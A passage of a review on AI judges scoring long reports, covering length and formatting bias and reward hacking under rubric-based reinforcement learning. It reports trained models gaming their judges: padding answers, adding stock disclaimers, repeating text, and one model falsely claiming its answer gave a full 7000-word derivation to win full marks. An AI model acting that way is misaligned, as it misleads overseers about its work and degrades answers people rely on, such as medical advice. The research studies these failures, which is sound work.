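An average correlation near zero could result from a preference for long reports on some tasks and short ones on others. Han and colleagues checked for this by calculating Pearson's correlation separately for each task, and found it was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 tasks. With only 16 reports per task, about 28 tasks would fall in that range by chance if length and score were unrelated, so there is no sign of opposing biases.

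The two studies are compatible because they gave the judges different tasks. Zarei and colleagues asked which of two very similar summaries was better overall, so a small difference could decide the verdict. Han and colleagues asked whether a report met specific requirements, and extra words help only if they meet one. The reports also differed far more in quality than the summaries did, so length was less likely to affect the verdict.

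They also used different kinds of evidence. *DEER* reports a correlation across finished reports, which can hide a bias. Suppose a judge adds half a point for every extra 1,000 words, but systems that write longer reports also reason worse and lose half a point per extra 1,000 words as a result. The correlation would be zero, yet padding any one report would raise its score. Something like this could be happening in *DEER*, where reasoning models without web search scored higher on report quality than deep research agents, which may well write longer reports.

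A correlation between length and score can also make judges seem more biased toward length than people are. *MMReview* (2025), a test of models as peer reviewers, found that models tended to give longer papers higher scores, a pattern that human reviewers did not share. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), nine judges scored 5,364 answers and summaries and gave longer ones higher marks. But the link effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for human ratings of the same texts, so the judges favored longer answers about as much as people did. People may have a length bias of their own, which this method would treat as quality.

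*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Some scores rise with length even when the judge has no preference for longer text. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* recommends giving a report's length alongside its number of effective citations, because a longer report has room for more of them.

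### Padding without new content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests length bias directly. A model expanded each of 50 answers to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts, and five judges then chose between the short and long versions or called a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. If a judge picks the longer answer in 60% of pairs and the shorter in 20%, the score is +0.40.

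| Judge | Bias towards the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. The positive scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much less likely to be. As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. So the judges could recognise missing content, but three of them also rewarded filler.

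Formatting had an even larger effect in the same study. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges preferred the one with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in 73% to 97% of 30 sampled pairs. Two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. If longer reports also have more headings and tables, some apparent length bias may be a preference for formatting.

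Reward models can be biased against longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a model to rewrite correct solutions to school maths problems, making them two to three times longer without changing the answer. Four of the five reward models tested then chose the correct solution over an incorrect one less often, with the largest drop from 81.2% to 56.2%. The fifth, an older type of model, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%, which suggests that it was responding largely to length.

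Wang and colleagues ran the padding test on 30 research reports, adding 40% more text from an unrelated kind of research or duplicating existing paragraphs. Compared with rescoring the unedited reports, padding raised scores by 0.0 to 1.1 points out of 100, depending on the judge and the type of padding. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. One judge's scores for the unedited reports fell by 2.5 points the second time, so padding would have appeared to lower that judge's scores if the padded reports had been compared with the first scoring.

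In the same study's ordinary results, longer reports scored higher. The trend for one judge implies about 3.1 extra points for a report 40% longer. The padded reports gained less than that on average, so at least part of the trend is probably because longer reports contain more of the required analysis. But with 30 reports, the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 3 points, so the judges may still modestly reward length itself.

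Unrelated text is also the easiest padding to ignore, because the judge looks for passages that answer a particular question and text about another industry contains none. Wang and colleagues did not test empty expansion on the topic itself, which a model is more likely to write. Adding accurate generalities about its subject could bring the invented report B from 1,800 words to the requested 3,000. Its length score on LongBench-Write would then rise from 66.7 to 100, and 20 true but trivial claims would raise its factual precision from 95% to 96%. Soumik's experiment is the closest test of how a judge would react to such padding. Three of the five judges preferred the expanded versions, but these were chatbot answers, not research reports.

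## What happens when models are trained on the scores

Editing reports to see how their scores change tests only the changes a researcher thought of. Training a model on the scores tests far more changes, because the model writes many thousands of answers and training reinforces whatever the high-scoring ones have in common. The model learns to analyse better if sounder analysis raises the score, but it learns to add stock disclaimers and extra lists if those raise it more easily.

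Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's score but lowers the quality that the score stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Developers use the score because they can't measure the quality directly. The two tend to rise together early in training, but they can diverge later, when the model moves towards unusual kinds of text that the judge has rarely seen.

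### Using a rubric as the reward

Reinforcement learning with a rubric repeats five steps:

1. The model reads a request, but not the rubric, and writes a group of 8 or 16 answers.
2. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer.
3. A program adds up the weights of the met criteria and divides by the total weight. The result, between 0 and 1, is the answer's reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the group's average.
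5. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

If four answers earn 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.4, so training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. This happens whether the last answer earned its extra 0.1 with a better argument or with a sentence that the judge misread.

### When the judge is wrong

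Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways this training can go wrong. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the judge may be right but the rubric may omit something important. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical requests and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science requests, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies, none of them used in the training, then graded the answers again.

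With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reward rose steeply while the panel's marks levelled off. The researchers regularly examined the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

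Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same divergence in *Rubric Dropout*. On a set of hard medical questions, the score from their training judge, GPT-4o mini, climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then declined. They tried ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. This helped, but on science questions the stronger judge's score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under ordinary training.

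*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more blatant case. One of the paper's trained models, asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, claimed that its answer gave the full derivation, was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, while another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, got 0.648.

By the end of training, a keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75% of the first model's answers. When the same judge marked the flagged answers again, with instructions not to credit such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The model had probably learned to make these claims before reinforcement learning began, from answers that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric.

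### Criteria of presence and absence

A better judge does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the untrained model. Three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
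|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters (roughly 350 to 950 words). The researchers think the weighting of the rubrics may explain this growth. About 90% of the weight went to presence criteria, which credit an answer for containing something, such as a list of at least three symptoms. Under 9% went to absence criteria, which credit it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule for a treatment.

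Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to any answer without knowing anything about the illness. Among answers to the same request at different points in training, longer ones tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but no more absence criteria (−0.005).

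The longer answers contained more claims and more incorrect claims, and their rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85 points. But the judges based this rating on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so an answer with three times as many claims and the same share of incorrect ones would get a lower rating. The share of incorrect claims had almost no correlation with how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.008). The model therefore probably made more errors mostly because it made more claims, but a patient who acts on one of those errors could still be harmed.

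Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations do not establish what caused the decline. They ran each training configuration only once and used models rather than people as judges. They also told the judges working without a rubric to look for conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, which favours shorter answers. On a separate set of medical questions from HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

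### The effect of adding up criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to a different cause, the weighted sum. When a program adds up points across criteria, an answer can make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric on a baby's fever gives 10 points for saying clearly when to seek urgent care, and 2 points each for mentioning ten other things, such as fluids and room temperature. An answer that mentions all ten but doesn't say when to seek urgent care gets 20 points out of 30. An answer that clearly says when to seek urgent care and mentions four of the other things gets 18.

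Before training any model on the scores, the researchers tested this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and rewording an answer changed it by about one point.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's detailed rubric for each question. Appropriateness was its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example whether an urgent referral is easy to find. A model judge applied the criteria and agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another.

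| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the sum of the criteria scores raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Reporting only coverage would have made the model look better overall.

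To remedy this, the researchers developed ProRubric, in which a model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria of a typical rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, the tests to expect, and clear communication. An answer that doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation earns nothing for the first group, no matter what else it says.

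For example, in reply to the message "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is to avoid burying an emergency referral in verbose text. The model trained with ProRubric wrote 5,277 characters and met both.

The researchers also ran comparisons in which a judge saw two anonymous answers and no rubric. Both models had a limit of 2,048 tokens. Excluding ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers, the ProRubric model won 83% of pairs in medicine and 79% in science. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had also written ProRubric's groups, which may have given the ProRubric model a slight advantage.

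ProRubric recovered only part of the lost appropriateness. In medicine, it did no better than asking the judge for one overall mark on the unchanged list of criteria, so most of the benefit there seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. In science, the overall mark recovered much less than ProRubric. Blind judges also disagreed about whether the ProRubric model gave better medical answers than the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 80%.

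Grouping also lowers scores on research questions. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards thorough coverage of a scientific literature, the ProRubric model scored 61.1 and the model trained on the sum scored 62.9. The ProRubric model tended to summarise the main methods and leave out the niche ones.

### Why a length penalty is not enough

Since trained models write so much more, one possible remedy is a length penalty. The third row of the table shows the effect of a simple version, halving the length limit. Answers became 42% shorter, but their appropriateness barely changed. The ProRubric answers were longer than these shortened ones and considerably more appropriate. A tighter limit leaves less room for easy points, but those points still count toward the reward, so the model fills the smaller space with the same kind of material.

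The experiment doesn't rule out harm from length, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and a stronger penalty might have done more. The researchers also tried a penalty for drifting from the untrained model. At its strongest setting, the answers shrank to about 4,100 characters and appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage rose by less than two points, so the model had learned very little.

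A more selective approach is to penalise unnecessary sentences. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats rubric coverage as a form of recall and adds a matching form of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and needed to meet a criterion. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a ten-sentence answer covers 80% of the rubric and eight of its sentences are correct and needed. With equal weights, its reward is 0.80. Adding ten more sentences, only one of them correct and needed, raises coverage to 85% but cuts precision to 9/20, or 45%. The reward falls to 0.59, whereas a reward based on coverage alone would rise to 0.85.

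Sentences that make the same point share one credit, so repetition doesn't raise the score the way it does with VeriScore. Compared with ordinary rubric training, the method kept coverage about the same and made the answers 2.6 times shorter. The trained model won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained one on medical questions, up from 10.6%. The comparison favored the method because the judge's instructions stressed conciseness and correctness, which the new reward also targets. The precision score also relies on a model to decide which sentences are correct.

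Lowering the length limit and rewarding precision both shortened the answers, but only rewarding precision improved them, so what a model leaves out matters more than how much it leaves out. This also makes it hard to tell whether a model is improving when its answers get longer during training. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes training a research agent on a judge's scores for the same four dimensions as RACE. The average response grew steadily longer, which the developers took as a sign of more detailed reports. They may be right, but the medical models' answers also grew longer and more complete while becoming worse in other ways.

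### LongWriter-Zero

For requests that need thousands of words, developers want longer outputs, and a reward can push in that direction too. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on three rewards:

- **Length.** A model estimates a suitable range for each request, even if the request states no length. A text within the range earns 1, and a text outside it earns less the further away it is. For a 3,000-word request the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so the invented report B, with 1,800 words, would earn 1,800 / 2,700 = 0.67.
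- **Quality.** A reward model that learned from people's choices between pairs of texts scores the writing as a whole.
- **Format.** A program checks the structure of the output and penalises repetition.

The program puts the three rewards on the same scale before averaging them, so that length can't outweigh quality. The model also plans before it writes. Without planning, its score on WritingBench was nearly the same (8.04 out of 10, against 8.12 with planning), but its rating on the pairwise test Arena-Write fell from 1,221 to 668. The WritingBench critic's scores apparently didn't reflect most of a difference that was clear in direct comparisons.

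LongWriter-Zero scored 86.3 on LongBench-Write, with 84.2 for length and 88.4 for quality. The length score measures something close to what the length reward trained, so the quality score is better evidence of how well the model writes. That score is three points above the best original LongWriter model's, but Mistral Large scored 88.3 without this training, and GPT-4o, which was also the judge, scored higher still. In a separate comparison on 200 real requests, human annotators preferred LongWriter-Zero to two larger models, though they declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did as judge.

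Wu and colleagues list three ways the model exploited its rewards. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning..." because they tended to raise the quality reward. It repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length, despite the penalty for repetition. It inserted sophisticated-sounding words that added nothing. Stronger checks reduced these behaviours but didn't eliminate them. The quality reward also isn't designed to check detailed facts, so a false claim in a well-written report probably wouldn't lower the model's reward.

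Training on scores may be safer for general writing than for medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models for writing tasks by adding up criteria. Appropriateness, measured there with four general criteria such as avoiding repetition, rose by 16 points, and two blind judges preferred the trained model in at least 98% of decided pairs. The researchers could not explain the difference. One possibility is that a story or an advertisement seldom depends on a single decision that extra material can bury.

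### When the score is only a measurement

A score that fails as a training target can still rank reports sensibly if they weren't written to raise it. Yang and colleagues found that their two judges' scores rose together for about the first 240 steps, which suggests that early gains in the reward were real. Mild selection did no harm either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, fine-tuning a model on answers that were each the best of six by rubric score raised its appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, while reinforcement learning on the sum of criteria lowered it to 26.0. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may have come from the quality of the example answers rather than the selection.

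Training on a score reveals which qualities it overlooks, and these gaps also affect the score's use as a measurement. Some tests of research reports, such as DeepResearch Bench II and DRBench Pro, consist largely of presence criteria, so the invented report C would lose little on them for its false claims or its length. ResearchRubrics is better protected because it includes negative weights. How much a gap distorts a leaderboard depends on how much the competing agents differ in the overlooked qualities, which these experiments do not measure.

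These studies also can't show how much the training would damage research reports. The medical and science studies used small open models, and the longest answers averaged about 2,000 words. Model judges gave nearly all the verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with the weak judge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the share of wrongly credited criteria grew about as much as it did in the 7-billion-parameter model. This makes it less likely that only the smallest models exploit their judges, but the best current agents still need to be tested.

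Leaderboard scores are also seldom pure measurements, since developers can train on the same kind of rubric that a test uses, and readers usually can't tell whether they have. A tester who suspects such training can have a second judge compare the reports without the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panels with and without the rubric chose the same winner on only 27.8% of the requests where both picked one.
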